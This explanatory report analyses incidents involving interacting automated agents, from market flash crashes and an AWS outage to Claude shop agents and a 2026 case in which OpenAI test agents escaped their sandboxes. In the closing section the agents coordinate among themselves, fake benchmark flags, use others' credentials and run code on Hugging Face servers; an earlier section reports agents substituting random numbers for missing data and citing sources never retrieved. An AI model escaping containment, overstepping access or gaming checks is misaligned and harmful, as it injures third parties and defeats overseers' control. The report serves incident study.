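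### How a thinning order book amplifies a sale

An electronic market matches buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell at stated prices. A seller who wants to trade immediately gets the highest bid first, then the next highest. The book's depth is the quantity available near the current price. Much of it comes from market-makers, firms that earn money by offering both to buy and to sell. Their programs can cancel those offers in a fraction of a second.

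Suppose buyers have bid for 100 contracts at every whole-dollar price from $100 down. An investor sells 100 contracts, which uses up the bids at $100 and lowers the best bid to $99. If the buyers keep their contracts, the price falls no further.

Suppose the programs that bought the 100 contracts sell them all again at once rather than hold them, and the next buyers do the same. After each price fall, market-makers also cancel half of their remaining bids.

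| Round | Bids at each price | Contracts sold | Bids used up | Best bid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | $100 | $99 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | $99, $98 | $97 |
| 3 | 25 | 100 | $97, $96, $95, $94 | $93 |

The price drop in each round equals the number of contracts sold divided by the number of bids at each price. Because the bids halve while sales stay the same, the drop doubles from $1 to $2 to $4, for a total of $7. The total would be $3 if the programs resold but the bids stayed at 100, and $1 if the bids halved but nobody resold.

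Traders can't foresee this from trading volume. Three hundred contracts change hands, three times the 100 that the investor sold, while the bids disappear. The price stops falling when someone willing to keep the contracts bids for all 100.

Real order books refill between sales, and programs don't all react the same way. But the official accounts of all three events include some version of this feedback.

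### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US shares were already falling that day amid worries about Greek government debt. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, told the Senate that the Dow Jones Industrial Average had lost 161 points, about 1.5%, by 2:00 pm in New York. Later that afternoon the index dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

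Investigators concentrated on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It trades on a single exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used the exchange's account-level records to reconstruct the sequence, given here in New York time:

- At 2:32 pm a large investor started a program to sell E-minis.
- At 2:42 pm high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little, switched from buying to selling.
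- By 2:45 pm there was a shortage of buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and traders were passing them on like a "hot potato".
- At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilised.
- From 2:46 pm longer-term buyers pushed the price up, and by 3:08 pm it was back at its 2:32 pm level.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It centres on the large sell order. The figures here come from a summary of that account by Kirilenko, who worked at the CFTC, and his team. The seller wanted to hedge its shareholdings, so that gains on the futures would offset losses if shares fell. Its program was set to sell 75,000 contracts at a pace equal to 9% of trading volume. It sold 35,000 of them, worth $1.9 billion,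 in 13 minutes.

Tying the pace of selling to trading volume can strengthen the feedback. If other programs pass contracts back and forth and volume doubles from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises the investor's sales from 900 contracts a minute to 1,800, even if nobody new wants to buy.

The fall then spread to shares. Arbitrage firms, which profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheaper E-minis and sold shares or funds that tracked the index. As share prices fell, many firms' trading systems paused automatically, then resumed with settings adjusted for higher risk, leaving few bids for individual shares. Some small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell shares once the price falls to a set level. These orders executed against "stub quotes", placeholder bids far below any realistic price, and exchanges later cancelled trades.

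Kirilenko and colleagues also sorted the 15,422 accounts active in the E-mini that day by type of trader. They classified 16 as high-frequency traders, and those 16 accounted for about 29% of the volume. During the fall, these traders bought 153,804 contracts and sold 152,436, so they kept fewer than 1% of what they had bought. Fundamental sellers, who sold to reduce their holdings, sold 83,599 more contracts than they bought, while fundamental buyers bought only 49,665 more than they sold. "Opportunistic" traders bought most of the difference, but only at much lower prices.

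High-frequency traders had also resold nearly everything they bought on each of the three days before 6 May. They traded in the direction of a price move for about five seconds and against it after ten. On 6 May they made this switch sooner, between two and four seconds after the move.

Kirilenko and colleagues changed the emphasis of their conclusion as the paper developed. In their early slides, they stated that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. In the May 2011 draft, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded. In the 2014 version, they wrote that the traders "contributed to it" by trading ahead of slower participants. In the version accepted by the *Journal of Finance*, they emphasised in summarising their main result that the traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

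These statements are compatible. Something high-frequency traders did every day can't explain why the crash came on 6 May, but it may help explain why prices fell so far once heavy selling began.

### The exchange's objection

The day after the regulators' report, CME Group (2010) argued that the large order was a legitimate hedge and too small to be blamed for the crash. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The steepest fall came in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the investor made less than 5% of the sales. The investor sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

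The exchange and the regulators hardly disagree about the numbers. If the program sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts as the price fell, it had just over half left to sell during the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues report that 498,542 contracts were traded during the fall, so the program's 35,000 made up about 7% of them.

The disagreement is about how to interpret those shares of volume. In the invented order book above, the investor makes none of the sales in rounds 2 and 3, when the price falls by $6 of the total $7. Yet without the investor's sale, the price would not have fallen. A seller's share of volume is therefore a poor measure of its effect on the price when other traders react to its sales.

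The regulators could still be wrong. As CME Group pointed out, sentiment was poor before the order arrived, and another seller might have set off the same reaction. But CME Group had a reason to defend its market and a customer's use of it. Its figures show that the investor didn't do most of the selling, but not how far the price would have fallen without the program.

### Navinder Sarao's orders

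In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. CFTC (2015) alleged that his program typically kept four to six exceptionally large sell orders in the book at neighbouring prices, and that on 6 May it ran for more than two hours immediately before the sharp drop.

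Sarao settled in 2016, admitting that he had manipulated the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash (CFTC, 2016). In the criminal case, he also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud.

Navinder Sarao's guilt doesn't settle how much he contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash. According to the court order's findings, as reported by Hedgeweek, his orders made up 20–29% of all the sell orders in the book, and he cancelled them at 1:40 pm Chicago time (2:40 pm in New York). The steepest part of the fall began about two minutes later, so if his orders did damage, they did it by making the market fragile beforehand.

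The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, describes the imbalance in the order book as one cause of the crash "among other factors" and alleges that Sarao contributed to that imbalance. According to the complaint, sell orders were more than twice as large as buy orders by early afternoon. If there were 200 sell orders for every 100 buy orders, and Sarao had placed 40 to 58 of those sell orders, the sell side would still have been 1.4 to 1.6 times the buy side without him.

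Even this subtraction assumes that everyone else would have left the same orders in the book without Sarao's. Spoofing works by changing what other traders do, so some buyers may have held back because they saw his orders. If so, removing only his orders understates his effect.

FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that Sarao's spoofing did not cause the crash because he had done the same thing over a long period without causing one. This is a good argument against treating spoofing as sufficient on its own, but the same conduct may still have triggered a crash when the market was more vulnerable.

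Investigators with a complete log can still miss a possible cause if they do not think to look for it. *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (Treasury & Risk, 2015) reports that James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, said investigators that year had the exchange's entire order book but did not look for spoofing because they were not considering it.

### US Treasuries on 15 October 2014

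No comparable seller emerged after the next event, which occurred in the market for US government bonds. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes and was back at 1.99% five minutes later. Bond yields fall when prices rise, so the price jumped and then mostly reversed. The yield's range for the day was 0.37 percentage points. It had been wider only three times since 1998, each time after major policy news.

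*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015) reports an investigation by staff from five public bodies, including the SEC and the CFTC. They obtained order and trade records from BrokerTec and eSpeed, two electronic platforms for Treasuries, and from CME, which runs the futures market. With these records, they could identify participants and reconstruct trading at intervals of a millisecond or less. For comparison, they collected data on 16 other days, four volatile and 12 unremarkable.

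The staff concentrated on the 12 minutes from 9:33 to 9:45 am. They tested several explanations for the move:

| Possible cause | What the staff found | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weak retail sales figures at 8:30 am | Yields fell by 11 basis points in 25 minutes, when about 2 would have been normal | The sharpest moves came more than an hour later, with no new information |
| Investors closing bets on higher interest rates | Significant changes in holdings on the day and in the two weeks before | Only modest changes in net holdings during the 12 minutes |
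| Large trades | Several before the 12 minutes, some as depth fell | Sizes were not unusual, and no direct link appeared during the 12 minutes |
| Dealers hedging options | Some market participants suspected it | Little data to check the claim |
| A surge in order cancellations | CME took longer to process orders just before the 12 minutes | Any causal link was unknown |
| Firms trading with themselves | More frequent during the 12 minutes | It also happened on the comparison days |

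The staff did find that the market had very little depth. Between 9:30 and 9:45 am, depth in the ten-year bond was about 20% of its average for that time of day, while trading volume reached six to ten times its usual level during the 12 minutes. Banks and principal trading firms had reduced depth in different ways. Banks quoted wider gaps between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered few or no bonds for sale on the Treasury platforms. Principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer program, kept their quotes close together but for smaller quantities, which accounted for most of the lost depth.

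A buying program in such a market quickly uses up the few offers and pushes the price up, and quoting programs may respond by withdrawing more. This is the same mechanism as in the numerical example, except that prices rise instead of fall. Principal trading firms placed the largest share of the orders that used up depth, but as a group they also continued to supply it throughout. The staff inferred from this that the firms were using more than one strategy.

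The staff named no single cause because none of the candidates explained why the move began at 9:33, why it reversed at 9:39 and why it happened on that day. They also lacked data on the large market between dealers and their customers, and on interest-rate swaps and options. A dealer could have bought Treasuries to offset a loss on options, and the logs would have recorded the purchase but not the reason for it. The staff described their findings as preliminary and listed conditions that probably made the market more volatile.

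### Sterling on 7 October 2016

The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016 and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, investigated with the Bank of England and published its findings in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017).

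Foreign exchange trading is spread across many venues and private deals, with no common record. The committee used anonymised data from Thomson Reuters Matching, a platform for dealers, and from CME's futures exchange. Each normally handles an estimated 5–10% of sterling trading. The Bank of England added information on client orders and options from the 12 most active banks in the sterling market.

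The committee divided the event into three stages. In eight seconds from 00:07:03, heavy selling took the pound from $1.2600 to $1.2494, but the market still worked normally. At 00:07:15, with the pound at $1.24, CME automatically paused futures trading for ten seconds. By 00:07:34 the price was $1.20, and sellers had used up every bid on several platforms. Seven seconds later, the pound hit its low on the Reuters platform, $1.1491. The recovery was slower, and by about 00:20 the pound had settled 2.2% below its earlier level.

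Early commentators blamed the sharp fall on a *Financial Times* article about the French president's demand for tough Brexit negotiations. The article appeared at 00:07:13, ten seconds after the fall began, so it can't have been the trigger. It contained no new information, although it may have added slightly to the selling.

The committee gave more weight to options. A bank that deals in currency options holds pounds or dollars to protect itself against small changes in the exchange rate. The amount it needs changes with the rate, and on 7 October the falling pound required banks to sell more pounds. Some options begin or end when the rate reaches a set level, which can make the required sale jump. Clients' stop-loss orders added sales as the price fell, regardless of how many buyers remained.

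The Bank of England used the 12 banks' positions to estimate that hedging and client orders could have required sales of about £3.5 billion between the highest and lowest prices. Trading on Reuters and CME in the surrounding ten minutes came to just over £2 billion. The largest potential sales were at around $1.24, where the market began to break down, and the selling pressure levelled off near the lowest prices.

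This is good circumstantial evidence, but the £3.5 billion is the amount of sales implied by the banks' positions the evening before. The committee doubted that the banks sold it all, since traders could delay hedges and the market could not have absorbed so much. The figure also covers sales through any venue, so it isn't directly comparable with volume on just two venues.

Market-makers had meanwhile withdrawn. Some relied on CME for prices, so when it paused trading they had less information for their quotes elsewhere. Some programs widened their quotes, while others stopped for between two and 30 minutes, and many needed a manager's approval to restart. The first pause came so soon after the large price moves that the committee could not separate the effects of the two. Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash* describes a later Bank of England study that compared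 price movements with trading volumes and found the later drops abnormal. This is consistent with a loss of market depth, but it doesn't establish why each firm withdrew.

The BIS committee concluded that several factors had combined to cause the sterling flash crash. It found little or no hard evidence of a mistaken order or market abuse but could not rule out either. The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* cites a *Financial Times* report that regulators had been looking at the activity of a Citi trader in Japan. Citi said its trading operations had functioned appropriately in a thin market. Whether one trader's decisions mattered can't be determined from anonymised trades, and the conduct of individual traders was outside the committee's remit.

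### Known sequences, uncertain counterfactuals

The five questions used for the 2011 book-price spiral show how much further the investigators got with the sequence than with its causes:

| Question | Flash crash, 2010 | Treasuries, 2014 | Sterling, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which program acted, and who operated it? | Large seller known within months, Sarao charged in 2015 | Participants known to the staff, but no decisive one found | Mostly unknown, because trades were anonymised |
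| What happened, and in what order? | Clear for the E-mini | Clear on the three platforms | Clear on two venues with a small share of trading |
| What rule drove each agent? | Clear for the large seller's pace and Sarao's tactic, inferred for most others | Inferred from trading patterns | Hedging and stop-loss rules known in outline |
| What did the interaction add? | Disputed | Not measured | Potential forced sales estimated, total effect unknown |
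| How did the rule arise? | Hedging for the large seller, manipulation for Sarao, otherwise mostly unknown | Not established | Partly known: limits on losses and the need to hedge |

In the book-price case, the two pricing rules were enough to calculate what the interaction had added. The market investigators had far more data but could not make the equivalent calculation. Their logs contained the orders that thousands of programs sent in response to actual prices, but not the orders those programs would have sent if the large sell order of 2010 had not been placed and prices had been different.

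The trading records are consistent with both the regulators' account and the exchange's, because the two differ only about what would have happened without the large order. Regulators can suppose that the market would have drifted lower without crashing, while the exchange can suppose that frightened sellers would have overwhelmed the few remaining buyers anyway.

Part of the disagreement would remain even if we knew every program's rule. In the invented order book, the price falls by $7. It would not fall at all without the investor's sale, and it would fall by only $1 without the reselling, or by $3 with steady bids. The sale, the reselling and the cancelled bids all contribute to the fall, so which one to call "the cause" depends on what the explanation is for. A regulator who wants to prevent another crash may care most about the condition that is easiest to change, while a court has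 to decide what one defendant did.

### The consolidated audit trail

Investigators of the flash crash could follow the E-mini on one exchange, but US shares trade on many venues, each with its own records. In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a common database, the consolidated audit trail. It is meant to record every order in US shares and share options from the moment a broker receives it, including any change or cancellation, each transfer to another venue and the final trade. Synchronised timestamps put these steps in order, and identifiers link them to the broker and the customer.

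With such a database, regulators can follow one customer across several brokers and exchanges without requesting and matching separate files, so they can find out much faster who sent an order and what happened next. The database does not record the trading program's code or the reason for an order, so investigators still have to infer whether a cancelled order was a change of mind or a deception. It also leaves out futures, so it would not have contained the large E-mini order of 2010 or Sarao's orders.

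## Failures in ordinary commercial use

Unlike the market investigators, a company that runs every program in an incident has both the programs' code and their logs. It can often also rerun the software under different conditions, so it should be able to work out what the interaction between the programs contributed to the failure. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose, which may be a few sentences to reporters or a minute-by-minute technical account.

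### Waymo's honking robotaxis

In the summer of 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis waited and recharged between rides in a car park in San Francisco's South of Market district. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that the cars began honking at each other on 28 July, loudly enough at night to keep people awake in the apartment buildings next door.

Waymo told ABC7 News that the honking came from software meant to prevent slow-moving crashes (*Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF*, 2024). A car honks when another vehicle reverses towards it, which on a street warns a driver backing out of a parking space. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes how the feature led to chain reactions in the car park. In a statement quoted by The Independent, Waymo said that the feature had worked well in the city but that the company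 "didn't quite anticipate" how often the horns would sound in its own car parks.

The honking needed more than one car, because a car alone in the car park would have had no reason to honk. Waymo's explanation leaves open how the cars affected each other. If a honk made a reversing car stop or change direction, it could have prolonged the jam and provoked more honking. The noise was only a by-product of many cars manoeuvring in a small space if the cars ignored the sound. The published statements are consistent with both possibilities, but Waymo's logs could probably show which is correct.

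After Waymo updated the software, The Independent watched a livestream of the car park and saw scores of cars moving around without mass honking, but the honking then returned. NewsNation counted at least two updates that had failed to stop it, and TechCrunch later reported that Waymo had resolved the problem again. If the reversing rule was the only cause, switching it off in the car park should have stopped the honking the first time. Either the update was faulty or incomplete, or something else was also setting off the horns.

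The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both record the case. The summary in the OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco* (2024) ends with Waymo promising a solution, so anyone relying on it would not learn how the case ended.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, published far more about its own failure. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) covers an outage in the Northern Virginia region that began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October and ended at 2:20 pm the next day. The outage started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

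Programs look up DynamoDB's network address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically with two kinds of program. A Planner monitors the machines that spread incoming traffic and regularly writes a new plan for the addresses. Three independent Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, copy the plans into DNS. AWS runs three so that updates can continue if one fails.

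Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the one in use. It then works through the list of addresses. When it has finished, it deletes any plans much older than its own.

On 19 October, one Enactor (A) fell far behind while another (B) worked at normal speed. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account.

| Step | Enactor A | Enactor B | Plan in use for DynamoDB's main regional address |
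|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, starts work and runs into delays | Idle | 99 |
| 2 | Still retrying other addresses | Applies plan 140 to every address | 140 |
| 3 | Reaches the main address and replaces plan 140 with plan 100 | Starts deleting old plans | 100 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 100 | None |

Deleting the plan emptied the main address record, so programs that looked it up could not connect. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply a newer plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

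Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which processes finish. A's check was correct when A made it, and B correctly identified plan 100 as out of date. It took both A's late write and B's cleanup to empty the record. B would have deleted a plan that nobody was using if A had not written its plan late. Without the cleanup, the main address would have kept an old list of machines, which might have caused some trouble but would not have left the record empty.

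AWS explains how the outage followed once Enactor A had fallen behind. An Enactor can get held up when another is updating the same address, but AWS does not explain why A's delays were unusually long on the night of 19 October.

The race condition also directly explains only the early part of the disruption. Engineers had restored the DNS records by 2:25 am, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the start, but problems continued for almost 12 more hours. Many of them began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software must hold a current lease, a kind of regular check-in, on each physical machine to start new virtual servers there. Many leases had expired during the DynamoDB failure. When the software tried to renew them all, the work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

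AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the management machines, and by 5:28 am the leases were back. A backlog of network settings then built up, and new servers went into service before their settings had arrived. As a result, automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers alternately failed and passed. The checks removed working equipment, which left some customers' applications short of capacity, until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am. AWS calls the race condition the root cause of the DynamoDB failure, which is fair, but the way its systems behaved during recovery contributed more to the length of the outage.

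### Where multi-agent failure shades into ordinary software failure

On a broad definition, the AWS outage is a multi-agent incident. The Enactors acted without a person approving each step, their actions affected one another, and customers suffered. It is doubtful whether an Enactor "chooses" anything, since the Planner determines what the addresses should be. But bordeebook's pricing program only multiplied a rival's price by a fixed number, so if we exclude the Enactors because their rules are simple, we also have to exclude the incident of the $23 million book.

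A more useful test than ownership is whether each program's behaviour depends on what the others do. Each bookseller's program set its price from the other's, and a Waymo car honked because another vehicle moved. The outage, by contrast, happened because Enactor A wrote plan 100 regardless of what B had done in the meantime. Ownership does not separate the cases, because Waymo owned all the cars in its car park.

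By that test, the outage is an ordinary failure of distributed software, in which several processes share a record and one overwrites another's work. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since an Enactor checks the plan in use before it starts and waits when another Enactor is blocking it. But it still helps investigators, because AWS could explain the fault from its code and timestamps without considering any Enactor's goals. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning them back on. The usual fix for a stale check is to make the check and the write a single step, so that nothing can change in between.

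Language-model agents can fail in the same way. If two coding agents edit the same file and the slower one saves an old version over a newer version, the fault may lie in how the software handles the file rather than in the agents' reasoning.

The choice of definition would also change the counts. Race conditions are common in large computer systems, and if all of them were included, they would far outnumber the rarer cases that interest researchers. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the Enactors use AI, so the outage would fall outside the OECD's definition of an AI incident. AWS publishes its own catalogue of post-event summaries. The two entries before the October 2025 outage are from July 2024 and June 2023, so the catalogue evidently covers only major events.

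### Project Vend's overnight conversations

Code and timestamps are much less helpful when the agents are language models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the second phase of an experiment in which a version of Claude, called Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's offices. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly by handing out discounts and free items, so Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave it a manager for the second, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and ruled on financial requests, and the two agents discussed strategy in their own Slack channel.

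Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In the exchange Anthropic published, an agent named Cash celebrates nearly 13 hours of work, $527 and an "infinite pipeline" of business across four continents. Another agent, Claudius, repeats the praise, adds to it and announces its own final conclusion.

It is debatable whether these conversations count as an incident. Anthropic reports no loss from them, although a night of messages uses computing power and the channel was for business. They are more interesting as evidence about the manager, whose job was to make Claudius more disciplined.

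After Cash arrived as manager, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. Anthropic concluded that Cash had not helped much and might have made things worse.

Anthropic says Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. For example, both agents were ready to go ahead with a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. Claudius might well have made this mistake alone, and adding Cash did not prevent it. The overnight conversations, by contrast, required a second agent that kept replying.

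Anthropic says it eventually stopped them with "more aggressive prompting", meaning firmer written instructions. It does not give the new wording or say how many nights were affected or which version of Claude was involved. The shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 during the second phase.

### Earlier drift between two copies of Claude

Anthropic had seen something similar before. A footnote in the Project Vend post cites the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes a "spiritual bliss attractor state". An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points.

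In tests, Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a set task. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies turned to consciousness or their own existence, and they usually went on to exchange thanks and spiritual or poetic language. The same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated test conversations in which the models had a task or role. Anthropic wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

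Project Vend adds a case in which the agents had an ongoing job with targets and customers. They still used business terms in their messages, putting revenue figures next to talk of eternity. Anthropic doesn't report how many conversations the shop's agents had, so we can't say whether the drift was more or less common there than in the tests.

A full explanation would have to cover why the conversations escalate and why they do so towards mysticism. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander proposed that Claude has a slight leaning in this direction, which grows as each copy responds to the other's output. The growth would compound, as it did with the book prices. If each message were 5% more effusive than the one before, the fiftieth reply would be about 11 times as effusive as the opening message (1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5). This calculation illustrates the idea but does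 not test it, because effusiveness has no natural unit.

Compounding would explain why the drift shows up when Claude talks to itself, since a human user will often change the subject or leave, but it would not explain where the tendency comes from. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems arose because it trains its models to be helpful, which made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Such training could plausibly make two agents praise each other more and more. But Anthropic does not offer it as an explanation of the overnight conversations, and it would not obviously lead the agents to talk about eternal transcendence.

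Stopping the drift with firmer instructions doesn't show what caused it, since the same instructions could stop drift that had many different causes. Replacing one of the agents with another company's model and leaving everything else unchanged would be more informative. If the conversations still escalated but towards a different subject, that would suggest that compounding is the general mechanism and that the mysticism comes from Claude.

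### The $47,000 loop

A far more expensive conversation between two agents has become a popular warning about multi-agent systems, but the evidence for it is thin. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the story as told by GetOnStack, a company developing a platform for running agents. The company had deployed four agents, built with the LangChain toolkit, to help users research market data. For 11 days, one agent kept asking another for help, and the other kept asking for clarification. The team had set no limit on the number of exchanges and no alert for rising costs. By the time anyone stopped the agents, the bill had reached $47,000.

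The published weekly costs were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, a total of $25,658. That leaves $21,342, or 45% of the $47,000 bill, unexplained. The rest might come from a further week or from costs other than the agents' use of language models, but ZenML does not account for it. Nor does *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, Data Party THU's condensed, first-person republication of the account. Neither version includes a bill or a log.

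Retellings have added details but no evidence. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a post on the blogging site Medium that mentions only "four LangChain agents". An article by the news site Tech Startups then gave the agents separate roles in research, analysis, verification and summary. Goryachev, who writes about handoffs between agents, dates that article to 14 November 2025 and says it reports an account by Teja Kusireddy. A later post, listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur, calls the two looping agents an Analyzer and a Verifier and dates the run itself to November 2025. That date may have come from the publication date of the Tech Startups article rather than from the run.

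Context Awesome's *awesome-agent-failures* displays a community list that also includes the story under real-world failures. The entry names the Analyzer and the Verifier and gives a duration of 264 hours, which is the same 11 days converted to hours, not a new measurement.

The only first-hand evidence for the story comes from the team, which had a product to promote. ZenML warns readers about this motive. A catalogue that requires only a word-for-word quotation could still include the case.

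The mechanism is believable because two agents that answer every message will continue until something stops them. But it would be unusual for the loop to run for eleven days without anyone intervening. *Measuring Agents in Production*, which surveyed 306 practitioners, found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The loop may have happened as described, but it is safer to cite it as an example of a possible failure than as a documented incident.

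### An Earth-science group's list of its own failures

Operators can also keep much better records of their own mistakes. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) list 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for climate and Earth-science research. They included an incident if someone had recorded it at the time or if they could trace it to a particular session, log, code change or published item. They left out failures in one system that they could infer only from protective code added later.

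The evidence varies a good deal from one system to another:

| System | Purpose | Main surviving evidence | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP-Forge | Analysing climate-model data | 260 transcripts from 117 sessions, and several audits | 8 |
| ClimSight | Answering questions about local climate | Little formal logging; some saved logs and dated code changes | 9 |
| ClimSight's risk-analysis variant | Assessing climate risks | At least 68 complete runs, with session notes and reviews | 7 |
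| PANGAEA-GPT | Searching and analysing an archive of Earth data | 53 evaluation runs; few logs of ordinary use | 3 |

The remaining incident occurred in both CMIP-Forge and the risk-analysis variant. After a download failed, agents put random numbers in variables named as if they held climate-model output.

Most of these failures would never have reached a public catalogue, because nothing crashed and the answers looked reasonable. For more than two years, ClimSight passed latitude and longitude to a biodiversity service in the wrong order and received species from the wrong part of the planet. One answer about an inland garden included a deep-sea fish, which the language model described as a sign of nearby marine systems. A check of one CMIP-Forge literature review found that 7 of the 21 cited identifiers had never appeared in any search result returned to the agent. To find such errors,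 someone with access to the code or the session logs had to look for them.

An operator's list has its own selection effects. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that scientific data should come with machine-readable instructions for agents, and they label each incident with the requirement or safeguard it supports. They had less reason to include failures that support neither. Their underlying audit notes are available only on request. They warn readers not to infer rates from the list, and the uneven logging alone justifies that warning. ClimSight has three times as many listed incidents as PANGAEA-GPT, but the difference may reflect how long people used each system and what they saved.

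Kuznetsov and colleagues describe two of the four systems as multi-agent, but hardly any of the incidents depend on agents affecting one another. The two that come closest are faults in caches, which store downloaded data for the software to reuse. In one, the cache's labels omitted the months requested, so the software later answered a request for the whole year with a file covering only June to August. In the other, the labels rounded map coordinates so coarsely that a request for one region could return data for a neighbouring one.

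Like the AWS outage, these failures passed through a shared record. The list does not show whether different agents made the earlier and later requests. A single agent making both would have received the same wrong data. Few of the group's problems may have come from interaction between agents, or the note-takers may have been more likely to record wrong answers than the exchanges that led to them.

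## Incidents investigated with the agents' transcripts

Transcripts are usually the most informative records of an incident with language-model agents, but companies seldom show them to outsiders. OpenAI showed them to three outside investigators in the summer of 2026, after agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators used the transcripts to correct the first public explanation of the attack. They could not establish how the agents had come to behave that way, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

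### An evaluation that reached real systems

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known security flaw into a working attack. Each agent receives a target program and must use a specific flaw in it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack succeeded. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment, and did not intend the agents to contact one another or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards. METR reports that the filters for dangerous cyber activity were deliberately off.

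Although the task was artificial, the agents entered real systems. They used other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face, ran their own code on its production servers, and obtained private database records and private repositories. They also took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had rented, and used it as a base for the attack.

METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. METR calls the research model HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model". OpenAI's own report calls its main model IM1 (Underhill, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*).

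OpenAI did not immediately know that its agents were responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs how the company found out, based on its talk at the Black Hat security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### From a request for help to an attack

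METR reconstructed the following sequence, with times in UTC:

- On 26 June agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI server from which they installed software packages. They were already leaving one another messages there.
- On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, replaced the server, which erased the old messages, and approved new experiments on 7 July.
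- Late on 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the new server to ask other agents for help. More than 50 agents were posting there within a few hours.
- Within hours the agents had also worked out how to produce the flag for any ExploitGym task.
- On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them.
- At about 04:40 on 11 July the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data it should have kept private. At around 16:00 another agent began running code on Hugging Face's servers.
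- At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents stopped running at the same moment.
- On 13 July Hugging Face locked out those that remained.

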